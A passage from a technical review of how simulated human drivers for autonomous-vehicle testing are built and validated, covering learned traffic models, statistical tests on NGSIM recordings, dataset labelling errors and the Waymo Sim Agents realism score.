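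Memory matters most in a driver model when an error lasts. Suppose 10% of drivers are distracted for two seconds when the car ahead brakes. A policy without memory that chooses an action five times a second might copy the average and have a 10% chance of failing to react at each step. It would then ignore the danger for all ten steps in only one in ten billion cases, instead of one in ten. Information about past movement helps a policy reproduce these lasting errors, because a driver who hasn't braked after a second is more likely to be distracted. SMART has this information, but SPACeR's simulated drivers do not.

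A cloned policy doesn't represent the causes of driver behaviour, which also limits the questions a tester can answer with it. With the evidence accumulation model, an engineer can double the length of glances away from the road and calculate the new reaction times. A cloned policy has no setting for glances, so the engineer would need recordings of drivers who look away for longer.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, build one such cause into a learned model of driving at urban intersections. The model ignores vehicles hidden behind other vehicles, so a simulated driver can't react to a car that a person couldn't see. Several smaller networks learn different styles of interaction, such as a fast, wide turn or a slow, tight one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the paths to make five features of each encounter, including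 the time left before a collision and the vehicles' closing speed, more typical of real encounters.

In encounters with a blocked view, hiding the vehicles the driver could not see halved the mismatch between simulated and recorded times taken to adjust speed. Across all encounters, the full agent's mismatch on the five features was 40% to 87% lower than SMART's. Their average path errors were almost the same (0.57 metres for the full agent and 0.59 for SMART), so a small path error does not guarantee that a simulated car interacts realistically with other traffic.

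The comparison favours the new agent, because SMART ran with placeholder maps and the reward used the same five features as the test. The reward also discourages rare, dangerous encounters, which is a weakness for safety work. It is higher for values that are common in the recordings, and a separate penalty deters vehicles from coming close. Hu and colleagues leave the question of how the agent responds to a car under test for future work.

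### Too few crashes to learn from

The first main objection to learned models is that their training data contain almost no crashes. Waymo's 487,000 training scenes last about 1,230 hours. With 12 vehicles per scene at an average of 20 miles per hour, they cover about 295,000 vehicle miles. At one crash per million miles, they would contain about 0.3 crashes, so the network has to generate what people do in the last second before impact with few or no examples to learn from.

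NeuralNDE uses crash statistics to set how often crashes occur. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead learn what crashes look like, training one network on ordinary driving and another only on human crash data. The second network takes seven numbers describing two vehicles: two for their relative position, two for their relative heading, one for their speed difference and one for each vehicle's speed. It compresses these into a compact "risk space". When the simulation detects a risky situation, the program adjusts the ordinary driving network until its predicted movements resemble a chosen kind of crash. The simulated driver can therefore behave normally for a while and then start to drive dangerously.

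This makes good use of scarce data, because the second network doesn't have to relearn ordinary driving. Lu and colleagues report that the method produces more varied scenarios than existing ones. But the program decides when to switch to risky behaviour, so the number of crashes in a test is not an accident rate. The seven numbers also describe how two vehicles moved but don't show why either driver failed to respond.

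The position paper *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes combining these ideas to generate near-misses that could plausibly have happened. The method would use varied driver models and real crash rates as a guide, then check that the simulated traffic stays statistically realistic. This would give researchers many more dangerous events to study, but they would still need real crashes as a check, because if the driver models misrepresent how people react in an emergency, the generated events will repeat that error.

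### When a machine behaves in a new way

The second objection is that recordings mostly show how human drivers react to each other. If an automated car stops for a plastic bag or always leaves a large gap when merging, drivers behind it may be surprised at first, and regular commuters may learn to cut into the gap. A network trained on older traffic has no examples of either reaction. Rahmani and colleagues warn that imitation agents may match recorded driving and still fail to respond plausibly when something in the scene changes, as it does when a tester inserts a new car.

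Waymo's recordings come from the sensors of its own cars, so many of the people in them were driving near an automated vehicle. This helps in modelling how people react to a car that behaves like the recorded ones, but helps less for another company's car or a new version of the software. Self-play can teach simulated drivers to avoid crashes in situations outside the recordings, though not necessarily in the way people would.

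Learned models can transfer to new roads. SMART scored 0.721 on Waymo's data after training only on nuPlan, compared with 0.759 after training on Waymo's. Hu and colleagues' agent, trained at one intersection, beat the SMART baseline at another and improved further after a single pass through local data. But these tests used ordinary human traffic, so they don't show whether the models can predict how people respond to a new autonomous car. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest a more relevant test, in which people drive alongside the simulated agents in virtual reality. Testers could use the same set-up to record how people respond to the new car and check whether the model predicts those responses.

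### Road users driven by language models

Simulations can use language models to create situations for which no recordings exist. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to control selected road users according to written roles, such as a person who fetches an object from the road. Every two seconds, the model receives its instructions, a description of the surroundings and the result of its last action. It then picks a walking direction and speed, or a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and ordinary software turns that choice into movement.

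The researchers used this to build SemanticPlan, a set of more than 230 scenarios based on nuPlan recordings. The best of the eight driving programs they tested for collisions scored 0.774 out of 1 for safety, so the scenarios expose weaknesses. Across ten scenario types checked, the agents carried out their intended behaviour 88.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% with a smaller language model.

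That figure measures how well the simulated agents follow instructions, so it doesn't show whether they behave like people. The simulated pedestrians moved at an average of 2.04 metres per second, twice the speed of those in the nuPlan recordings, perhaps because their assigned roles included errands. The agents' reaction times are also artificial. If a hazard appears just after the model has produced a decision, the agent can't respond for almost two seconds, however alert the person it represents.

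Running the agents live is also slow. Three runs of a simple driving program through the scenarios that test judgement took 15.1 hours on eight graphics processors. For the collision tests, Gu and colleagues generated the pedestrians' paths in advance and replayed them for every driving program. This cut the time to 1.5 hours, but the pedestrians could no longer react to the car under test. Language-model agents are useful for inventing strange situations, but there is no basis yet for using them to estimate how often such situations occur or how quickly people respond.

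### Choosing between learning and theory

A learned model is the better choice for filling a simulation with ordinary traffic if there are plenty of recordings from similar roads. It captures many small driving habits at once, handles dozens of road users and can run fast. Level-k drivers also scale to many cars, but someone has to choose their level-0 rule and their goals.

A model built from theory is better when the test depends on why people make a mistake or the situation is new. An engineer studying the effect of longer glances, a different alert or an unfamiliar kind of car needs a model in which those things can change. Theory also helps when data are scarce, as in Sun and colleagues' study of merging at a roundabout.

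Many tests need both a learned model, to produce the traffic that leads up to a conflict, and a model of attention and reaction, to take over control of the driver who has to respond. The second model must start with a plausible state of attention, which the learned model doesn't supply. If it always starts with an attentive driver, the simulation will again leave out drivers who were looking away.

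## Testing a driver model against recorded choices

A simulated driver needs to be checked against human choices, whether it comes from theory or from a neural network. The most direct way is to compare the model's predictions with recorded drivers' choices, one decision at a time. Albaba and Yildiz did this for their level-k drivers, which were trained by reinforcement learning rather than on recordings. The best version passed in about three-quarters of the situations tested, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model chooses as people do than it seems.

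### From video to choices

The recordings come from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), an American government project that filmed traffic from tall buildings in 2005. Albaba and Yildiz used 15 minutes of morning traffic on the US-101 freeway in Los Angeles, with 2,168 drivers, and 15 minutes of evening traffic on I-80 near San Francisco, with 1,835. Their check had five steps:

1. Clean the trajectories. They replaced impossible jumps in speed with values on a straight line between the neighbouring ones, then recalculated the accelerations.
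2. Define states and actions. A state is a combination of observations, such as "the car ahead is close and approaching". Distances below 11 metres count as close and those above 27 metres as far, because about half the gaps on US-101 lie in between. There are seven actions: holding speed, two strengths of braking, two of accelerating, and a lane change to either side.
3. Count what each driver did in each state. A driver who met a state five times and braked in four of them has a braking frequency of 80%.
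4. Compare these frequencies with the model's probabilities. A statistical test decides whether the state passes, and the driver's score is the share of states that pass.
5. Repeat the comparison with data from another place. The I-80 recordings had no part in building the model.

The last step guards against a model that fits only the road where its data was recorded. Holding back random frames from the same recording would be a much weaker check, because frames from one encounter are nearly copies of each other. That is why the neural network for roundabout merging did so much worse on new encounters. But I-80 is fairly similar to US-101, since both are busy Californian freeways that the same project filmed in the same year.

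### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For the fourth step, Albaba and Yildiz used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It puts the actions in a fixed order and adds up their probabilities from first to last. The test statistic is the largest gap between two running totals:

D = max |H(x) − S(x)|,

where H(x) is the model's total probability for all actions up to x, and S(x) is the share of the driver's recorded choices up to x. The tester then calculates how often a gap at least this large would arise by chance if the driver really followed the model. If the answer is below 5%, the test rejects the model for that state.

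Suppose a driver encounters the same state three times and brakes every time, while the model being tested chooses at random between braking, holding speed and accelerating.

| | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's running total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Driver's running total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The largest gap is 2/3. If the model were right, all 27 possible sequences of three actions would be equally likely, and only two of them (three brakes or three accelerations) would give a gap this large. A gap this large would therefore have a probability of 2/27, or 7.4%, so the test doesn't reject the random-choice model even though the driver always brakes.

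*Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions* (Arnold and Emerson, 2011) uses the same numbers to show why discrete data need their own calculation. The standard method for continuous data gives 13.9% instead of 7.4%, which makes the test even more lenient. The tables for continuous data require a gap of at least 0.708 to reject a model when there are three observations (Massey, 1951, *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*) and 0.563 when there are five (*Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tables*). Albaba and Yildiz used the exact method for discrete data, but three observations provide little information whatever the method.

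The result also depends on the order in which the actions are listed. If the driver in the example holds speed three times instead of braking, the largest gap is only 1/3, and the probability rises from 7.4% to 78%. Even if the driver held speed ten times out of ten, the probability would be 6.8%, still too high to reject random choice. Braking, holding speed and accelerating have a natural order, but a list that also includes lane changes to the left and right does not, so the tester's arbitrary choice of order can decide whether a state passes.

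### What the success rates mean

Albaba and Yildiz tested two versions of their model, one given exact distances and speeds and one given only coarse categories. They also tested a benchmark that chooses among the seven actions at random. In a later thesis, *Predicting human behavior using static and dynamic models*, Albaba (2021) added the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. The table gives the average share of states in which each model passed.

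| | US-101, at least 3 visits | US-101, at least 5 visits | I-80, at least 3 visits | I-80, at least 5 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact observations | 76.7% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Coarse observations | 40.2% | 34.8% | 46.4% | 41.9% |
| Random choice | 34.0% | 20.5% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 2.5% |

Albaba and Yildiz call a state successful when the test doesn't reject the model, though they acknowledge this only means there is too little evidence against it. Every model's score therefore falls when a state must have five visits to count, rather than three. A stricter threshold also lowers scores. When Albaba rejected models at the 10% level instead of 5%, the best score on US-101 fell from 76.7% to 68.2%, with the same model and drivers. Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues had already explained in *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with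 Traffic Data* (2019) that drivers visit most states so rarely that even a "dumb policy" is hard to reject.

The size of the errors gives a better idea of the fit. In the US-101 states where the best model passed, its probabilities differed from the recorded frequencies by a total of 0.71 across the seven actions. (The paper labels this figure an average, but the thesis gives an average of 0.10, a seventh as much.) To match the recorded driver, the model would have had to shift about 36% of its probability to other actions. Part of that gap is noise, since three visits give only a rough idea of a driver's habits, but most readers would not call such a loose match a success.

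Comparing the models is more informative, because all were tested against the same drivers. The best model passed the test more than twice as often as random choice on US-101 and almost five times as often on I-80, so its choices resemble those of real drivers. The coarse model beat random choice by only six percentage points on US-101.

Even the ranking can mislead, because random choice scored better than the Intelligent Driver Model on both roads. A driver who chose at random would change lanes in two of every seven decisions, brake hard in another, and soon crash, while the Intelligent Driver Model can follow another car. The Intelligent Driver Model scores worse because it predicts nearly the same acceleration every time a situation recurs, so the test penalises it heavily when a driver does something else. Random choice spreads probability so widely that it is seldom far from any small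 set of observations. The test therefore favours vague models over precise ones, which is the wrong bias when choosing drivers for a simulation.

The test can also reject a good model, because it assumes that each visit is a new decision. NGSIM recorded ten frames a second, and drivers hold the brake for much longer than a tenth of a second. If every frame counts as a visit, one decision to brake for half a second becomes five identical observations. A model that correctly gives braking a 40% chance would then fail, because the probability of five independent choices to brake is only 1%.

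### How the comparison hides rare actions

Before the test, Albaba and Yildiz raised every probability below 0.01 to 0.01, in both the model and the recorded frequencies, and rescaled the rest. This keeps near-zero probabilities from dominating the result, but it also makes a driver who brakes hard once in 10,000 decisions look the same as one who does so once in 100. At one decision a second, the first brakes hard about every three hours and the second every 100 seconds. For a car following close behind, that difference could matter more than everything else in the comparison.

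Removing the floor would help little, because the test uses only the largest gap in the running totals. The difference between a 0.01% and a 1% rate of hard braking shifts a total by less than 0.01, so the standard test would need roughly 18,000 visits to one state to detect it. Counting hard braking directly requires far fewer visits. In 500 visits, the second driver would brake hard about five times, which would be practically impossible if the true rate were 0.01%.

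### Stronger checks

Held-out likelihood gets more information from the same recordings. The tester sets aside some drivers, fits the model to the others and then calculates the behaviour-cloning loss on the drivers set aside. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits per decision, and lower is better. For the driver who braked three times, random choice among three actions scores 1.58 bits per decision, and a model that gives braking an 80% chance scores 0.32. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects neither model, but the recording is 14 times as likely under the second. Over ten such states, that ratio grows to more than 200 billion. Evidence from many rarely visited states therefore adds up, even when the evidence in each state is too weak for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to reject a model. To allow for the similarity of neighbouring frames, the tester can calculate the score separately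 for each driver and check whether one model scores better for most of them.

The score also penalises overconfidence. The penalty is 13.3 bits when an action happens that the model gave a 1-in-10,000 chance, compared with 6.6 bits for a 1-in-100 chance. But the average over all decisions is a poor measure of how well the model predicts rare ones. If drivers brake hard once in 1,000 decisions and the model predicts half that rate, the score worsens by only about 0.0003 bits per decision.

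A calibration check tests those decisions separately. The tester collects all the moments when the model gave hard braking a probability of about 1% and counts how often the driver braked hard. In 10,000 independent moments, this should happen about 100 times, give or take 20, so a count of 150 would show that the model underestimates how often drivers brake hard. A model that predicts the average rate everywhere also passes this check. Londner and Moss's average pilot had the right overall response rate and still made TCAS look safer than it was. The tester therefore has to repeat the check within the kinds of situation that matter, such as short gaps or high closing speeds.

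These checks all start from situations that real drivers reached, while long simulations also test the model in situations that its own earlier choices led to. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's cloned policy, for example, matched nearly all the recorded actions but crashed often when it controlled every car. Long simulations can also reveal a fault in policies without memory, which can match how often drivers brake but not how long they brake. To find this fault, the tester compares how long simulated and recorded drivers brake or stay too close to the car ahead.

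### When different models fit equally well

A model can pass all these checks and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose 30% of drivers in a recording go first at a narrow gap. A noisy-choice model fits this if every driver has a 30% chance of going, and a fixed-type model fits it equally well if 30% of drivers always go and the rest always yield. If each driver appears only once, the two models have the same likelihood however much data is collected. If the same drivers appear twice, the noisy-choice model predicts that 9% will go both times, while the fixed-type model predicts 30%.

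The choice of driver model affects how well the system under test performs. An automated car that learns from a driver's first move would do well against drivers of fixed types, but would gain nothing from that learning against noisy drivers.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value. The tester can check this by simulating drivers with known parameters, fitting the model to their choices and seeing whether the fit recovers the original values. The tester can also fix one parameter, such as λ, at a series of values and refit the others each time. If the held-out score barely changes, the recordings can't determine that parameter. The tester should then run the safety test with several of the equally good fits. If the accident rate is similar in all of them, the uncertainty barely affects the result. If not, the tester has to report the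 whole range or find data that can separate the fits.

Correlated variables cause a milder form of the problem. In heavy traffic, neighbouring cars travel at similar speeds, so it is hard to tell from recordings whether a driver responds to the speed of the car ahead or to their own. Chung and colleagues reduced this correlation in their study of lane changes by using the speeds of neighbouring cars relative to the car changing lanes. This makes the separate effects easier to estimate, but the scale of λ is still arbitrary.

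### Errors in the NGSIM recordings

All these checks assume that the recording is accurate. But a camera measures only positions. Researchers calculate speeds and accelerations from the changes between frames, which greatly increases the noise, as *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) points out. At ten frames a second, a 10-centimetre error in one frame changes the calculated speed by 1 metre per second and the acceleration by up to 20 m/s², about twice that of gravity. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) shows a driver who seems to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second, in the same 15 minutes of US-101 traffic that Albaba and Yildiz used.

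Smoothing removes the most extreme values, but the remaining errors can still change a driver's recorded state. Albaba and Yildiz count another car as approaching if the gap closes by more than 0.1 metres per second, and a 10-centimetre error in position produces a speed error ten times that large. Some of the variety in what drivers appear to do in the "same" state may therefore come from camera measurement errors.

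Other faults affect whole vehicles. According to *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduced drone recordings of German highways, the raw NGSIM data contain collisions that never happened. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) shows a vehicle on I-80 that was recorded under another vehicle's identity after changing lanes. Action frequencies calculated from such a record would combine two drivers' choices.

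Coifman and Li (2017) concluded in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that no cleaning or interpolation of the published data can correct the errors. They later traced one cause in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (2024). Most of the seven camera views of I-80 overlapped slightly, but the NGSIM team assumed that each began exactly where the previous one ended, so a car appeared to jump forward as it passed from one camera to the next. After smoothing, the jump looks like a burst of speed. Coifman and Li tracked the vehicles again by hand in the first of the three I-80 recordings, which increased the number of vehicles by 23%. Albaba and Yildiz used a later recording, so the new tracks can't show which of their passes and failures came from bad data. Running the driver-model test on both versions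 of the first recording would at least show how much such errors change the scores.

### Errors in the Waymo recordings

Many newer driver models rely on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Waymo's software smooths each path, estimating each point using frames from before and after it. This reduces noise but also blurs sudden actions. If the smoothing averages over one second, for example, a driver who brakes abruptly appears to start braking gently half a second early. A model fitted to such data could learn reaction times that are too short.

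In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the dataset misses real behaviour by comparing it with their own helicopter video of driverless robotaxis in Phoenix. They concluded that it contains too few short gaps and sharp decelerations. The clearest result is for cars starting at a green light. In Phoenix, robotaxis crossed the line about two seconds after the human driver ahead, a shorter interval than any in the Waymo data. The researchers timed these crossings by hand from the video, so tracking errors can't explain the difference, but there were only seven crossings.

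The evidence about human drivers is mixed. In the Waymo data, the second car in a queue followed the first after an average of 2.89 seconds, compared with 2.31 seconds in an older study of three American junctions. But the intervals between human drivers in Phoenix did not differ significantly from those in the Waymo data.

Zhang and colleagues also tried something close to a held-out likelihood test. They used the Waymo data to estimate how likely a car slowing to a stop behind another is to move from one combination of gap, speed and relative speed to the next within a tenth of a second. They then used these estimates to score 38 stops from Phoenix. The average probability was 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the Waymo stops, which had an advantage because the estimates came from them. The 0.63 also doesn't fit the published formula, which spreads each Phoenix observation over several categories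 to allow for measurement error. With a typical error of 1.5 metres in the gap and categories one metre wide, no step could score above about 0.26.

A second comparison, based on the shapes of the paths, found a difference with a reported probability below 0.0001 of arising by chance. That probability is too low, because the calculation treats 29,450 distances between pairs of stops as independent when they involve only 38 stops from Phoenix. The two sets of recordings also differ in city, year and robotaxi software, so Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the difference to smoothing alone. The Waymo data contain inaccuracies, so Chung and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Zhang's study, present their own results from the data as a demonstration of a method.

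Testers can reduce the effect of such errors by smoothing the simulated paths in the same way as the recorded ones before comparing them. They can only approximate this with the Waymo data because the company's processing is proprietary. A small set of independent video, timed by hand, is a useful second check on the most important actions, such as hard braking. It is also a useful check on scores for whole traffic scenes, which the same errors affect.

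## Scoring the realism of whole traffic scenes

A model can give every driver the right probabilities and still produce traffic that never occurs on real roads. Suppose that in recordings of cars meeting at a narrow gap, one car always goes while the other waits, and each side goes first half the time. A model that gives each driver a 50% chance of going is correct for each driver considered alone. But if the simulation draws the two choices independently, both cars go in 25% of encounters and both wait in another 25%, although neither outcome appears in the recordings.

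A scene-level score compares recorded traffic with traffic in which all the road users are simulated together, so each agent's result depends on the others. A parked car in exactly the right place still gets a low interaction score if another simulated car drives into it, as *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

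A team at Waymo created a widely used score of this kind for a public competition, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. It works as follows:

1. The entrant's model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.
2. The model simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second. It has to control Waymo's car separately from the other road users, so that the same traffic could in principle surround a new version of the car's software.
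3. The scoring program measures features of each road user's movement, such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and road departures.
4. For each feature that changes from step to step, the program pools the values from all 32 runs into a histogram, which gives the share of values in each range, or bin. Collisions and road departures get a single yes or no per run.
5. The program looks up the probability that the histogram gives to what really happened at each step, and averages these probabilities on a logarithmic scale.
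6. A weighted average of the features gives the scene's score, and the average over about 44,500 test scenes gives the model's score.

For one feature of one road user, the fifth step is

m = exp[(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ)],

where xₜ is the recorded value at step t, p(xₜ) is the share of simulated values in the same bin, and T is the number of steps. The comparison runs in this direction because each scene has only one recorded future, while a model can generate as many as the test needs.

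### An example with three bins

Suppose the only feature is speed, divided into three bins, and a model simulates one car four times for five steps each. That gives 20 simulated speeds to compare with five recorded ones.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated values | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Share of simulated values | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Recorded values | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The recorded car was at medium speed for three steps and slow for two, so the score is (0.5³ × 0.2²)^(1/5) = 0.35. If the model had copied the recording exactly in all four runs, the shares would be 40%, 60% and 0%, and the score would be (0.6³ × 0.4²)^(1/5) = 0.51. No simulation can score higher on this recording. The highest possible score is therefore below 1 whenever a car's speed changes bins, and it varies from scene to scene.

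The order in which speeds occur also doesn't affect the speed score. If the real car in the example slowed down at the end, a simulated car that started slowly and then sped up would still score 0.51 for speed. Montali and colleagues designed the score this way so that simulated drivers don't have to do everything at the same moment as the recorded ones. The acceleration feature would detect this reversal, but not a driver who slows briefly at six seconds instead of two. If a pedestrian was crossing at two seconds, only the distance and collision features could reveal the mistake.

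A single empty bin could reduce the score to zero, because the formula multiplies probabilities. The program therefore adds 0.1 to the count in every bin.

### The 2025 rules and scores

Waymo's *Sim Agents* scores from different years are not comparable because the scoring rules have changed. In March 2024, Waymo smoothed the speed and acceleration measurements and replaced the square boxes in its collision check with capsules, which fit real vehicles better. According to the *Sim Agents* page, the 2025 score adds a feature for running red lights and applies time to collision only to vehicles.

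Pei and colleagues give the 2025 weights, along with the results for their own model, SMART-R1:

| Feature | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.387 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.408 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.522 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.661 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.10 | 0.392 |
| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.971 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.682 |
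| Road departure | 0.25 | 0.955 |
| Red-light violation | 0.05 | 0.982 |

The weighted scores add up to 0.7858, including 0.48 from the collision and road-departure scores. That total put SMART-R1 first on Waymo's 2025 leaderboard, ahead of two other imitation models with 0.7852 and 0.7846. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) still ranked SMART-R1 first among the methods it compared in July 2026, with a slightly lower score of 0.7855. Waymo isn't holding a formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit models to the leaderboard, according to its *Challenges* page.

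In Lu, Zhu and Wang's table, the practical range of scores runs from 0.3985, for cars that simply keep their last speed and direction, to 0.8330, for exact copies of the recordings. SMART-R1's score is 89% of the way up that range.

The leading models' scores are too close for their ranking to mean much. *RLFTSim* (2026) reports a standard error of about 0.0003 for scores on Waymo's validation scenes, which is half the gap between first and second place. The paper reports a higher score, 0.7867, for its own model, but this figure doesn't belong in the official ranking because the paper gave every model the maximum score for red lights. It also warns that scores may have stopped rising because of faults in the measure rather than because the simulators are nearly perfect.

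### How the score responds to crashes

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the measure by changing recordings in controlled ways and scoring the results. She began with scenes with no collisions or road departures, where a perfect copy of the recording scored 0.82 and a random policy scored 0.454.

Cornelisse then marked each car in the perfect copy as colliding once in each of the 32 runs. The score fell by exactly the weight of the collision feature, 0.25, to 0.57, although the rest of the driving was still perfect. But when she marked a collision at every time step of a single run and left the other 31 unchanged, the score barely changed. The program records only whether a car collided at any point in a run, so n runs with collisions lower the score by about 0.25 × n/32. One such run lowers it by less than 0.01, whether the collision lasts one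 time step or the full eight seconds.

If every road user in a model's simulations collided in 1% of runs, each would crash about once every 13 minutes, far more often than real drivers do. Yet the model's realism score would be only about 0.0025 lower than if its traffic never crashed. That difference would drop the model several places on the leaderboard, but matching speeds and distances slightly better could make up for it.

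### False crashes in the recordings

The recordings contain many apparent collisions that never happened. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% included a road departure. The dataset shows ordinary driving, so she attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors. Lu, Zhu and Wang report a similar share of road departures, about 17%. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) counts collisions only among moving road users because stationary vehicles may overlap others from the start of a scene.

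To see how these errors affect the score, Cornelisse created an imaginary driver who follows the recorded paths exactly but never collides or leaves the road. This driver scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. Where a recording contains a false collision, the scoring program rewards simulations that reproduce it, so a driver who avoids the collision loses almost all the points for that feature.

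The error rates explain only about half of the loss. If each false event removed the feature's full weight from one road user's score, the total loss would be 0.25 × 0.042 + 0.25 × 0.163 = 0.05, but the score is about 0.10 lower than a perfect copy's. Cornelisse counted errors only among the road users that Waymo recommends for prediction, whose recordings are cleaner than the rest. Noisier recordings of the other road users could account for some of the difference.

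Cornelisse's imaginary driver is perfect on every other feature, so no policy that avoids all collisions and road departures could score above 0.72 on the same scenes. Models that score 0.78 therefore probably get some of their points by reproducing false events, which they can do when an error is visible at the start, such as a parked car that already overlaps the edge of the road. *RLFTSim* supports this explanation. When a SMART model was trained to have fewer collisions and road departures, its score fell from 0.7804 to 0.7786, and almost all of the fall came from the map features.

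### Should a simulator lose points for never crashing?

Cornelisse mainly wants software that drives well, and a score that ranks a flawless driver near the bottom is unsuitable for that purpose. Montali and colleagues aim instead for realism, which they say requires agents to produce a mix of situations that matches real driving, including accidents. Several entrants had designed their models to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues describe this as cutting off the tail of the distribution, because real traffic includes distracted drivers.

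The score's aim is right for testing automated cars, because a simulation without human error should score worse than one with the right number of mistakes. But the points that Cornelisse's driver lost have almost nothing to do with human error. The recordings contain almost no real crashes, so if they were labelled accurately, a driver who never crashed would lose almost no points. The driver lost points because of inaccurate labels and the heavy weight that the score gives them.

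Cornelisse recommends separating safety from human-likeness and treating collisions and road departures as failures, not as events to reproduce. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) similarly uses the share of valid scenes as its main measure and Waymo's score only as a supplement. This approach suits driving software and ordinary background traffic, but a simulator that correctly included distracted drivers would fail the test. For safety work, it would be better to remove the mislabelled events and compare the simulated crash rate with accident statistics.

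### Counting crashes and near-crashes

A realistic entry in Waymo's challenge would contain roughly one crash in 1.4 million runs. If each scene has a dozen vehicles moving at an average of 20 miles per hour, the 32 runs of all 44,500 test scenes add up to about 760,000 vehicle miles, and a realistic crash rate is about one per million miles. A simulator that produced 100 crashes would have vehicles crashing far too often. Counting the crashes would reveal this, but the effect on the simulator's realism score would be too small to see.

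*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) shows how far realism scores and crash rates can diverge. It compares a fine-tuned SMART model with policies trained by self-play, one with an added penalty for departing from 30 minutes of recorded human driving.

| | Realism score | Agents that collided when the model controlled everyone |
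|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned SMART | 0.755 | 6.1% |
| Self-play with human data | 0.725 | 0.2% |
| Self-play alone | 0.680 | 1.0% |

The most "realistic" model had the most collisions.

Cornelisse and colleagues also measured the severity of collisions by how much a car's velocity changed at impact. Against replayed human drivers, this change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the collisions caused by the self-play policy, compared with 2.0% for the version with human data. These percentages correspond to 20 of 86 collisions and 1 of 51, but the same table lists 213 and 62 collisions, so the exact figures are uncertain. A simulator can produce the right number of crashes but make them too mild or too violent, and comparing their severity with accident records would detect this.

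Near-crashes are much more common than crashes, so a tester can estimate their rate from less data. If a tester finds 100 independent near-crashes in recordings, chance alone makes the estimated rate uncertain by about 20%. The tester must use the same definition of a near-crash, such as a time to collision below one second, for real and simulated traffic, and must check that tracking errors aren't producing false events.

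A simulator can match the real near-crash rate and still get the crash rate wrong. Suppose two simulators each produce 1,000 near-crashes. If 1 in 200 becomes a crash in the first and 1 in 20 in the second, they produce 5 and 50 crashes. The difference comes from how drivers react in the last second, which a count of near-crashes doesn't measure.

### Gap acceptance and yielding

Cornelisse also asks for tests of how drivers coordinate, such as whether they accept a gap or give way. To test gap acceptance, the tester sorts the gaps that drivers were offered by length and compares how often recorded and simulated drivers took them. Suppose the results for cars turning across oncoming traffic are:

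| Gap | Recorded drivers who went | Simulated drivers who went |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 5% | 20% |
| 5 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 7 seconds | 95% | 80% |

If all three gaps are equally common, both groups go half the time. But when an automated car leaves a three-second gap, drivers would turn in front of it four times as often in the simulation as on the road. About 100 gaps of that length are enough to show the difference clearly, since the tester would expect five drivers to go and see about 20.

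For yielding, the tester compares who goes first, how long the encounter lasts, and how often both drivers go or both wait. These comparisons quickly reveal the flaw in the model that draws each driver's choice separately at the narrow gap. Both cars go in a quarter of its encounters, so there is only a 0.3% chance of seeing no such clash in 20 encounters.

Hu and colleagues measure encounters at intersections in more detail. They record the time to collision and the closing speed when a driver starts and finishes adjusting speed, and how long the adjustment takes. These measurements can reveal a driver who avoids a collision but starts braking too late. Waymo's score pools all the time steps, so it can miss late braking if the overall mix of speeds and distances looks right.

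Tests like these are especially useful when a new automated car joins the traffic. Replayed drivers can't react to it, and simple rule-based drivers are too accommodating, according to Montali and colleagues. Waymo's challenge doesn't directly test how simulated drivers react to a new car, because the entrant also supplies the model that drives Waymo's car. Montali and colleagues suggest adding driving software that the entrant doesn't control, so that a tester could check whether the simulated drivers still yield at plausible rates when the car hesitates or merges sharply.

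This would also expose a shortcut used by one 2023 entrant, whose model discarded any predicted future that contained a collision and drew another. In a safety test, the same procedure could remove crashes caused by the system under test and make that system look safer than it is.

### Patterns that take minutes to develop

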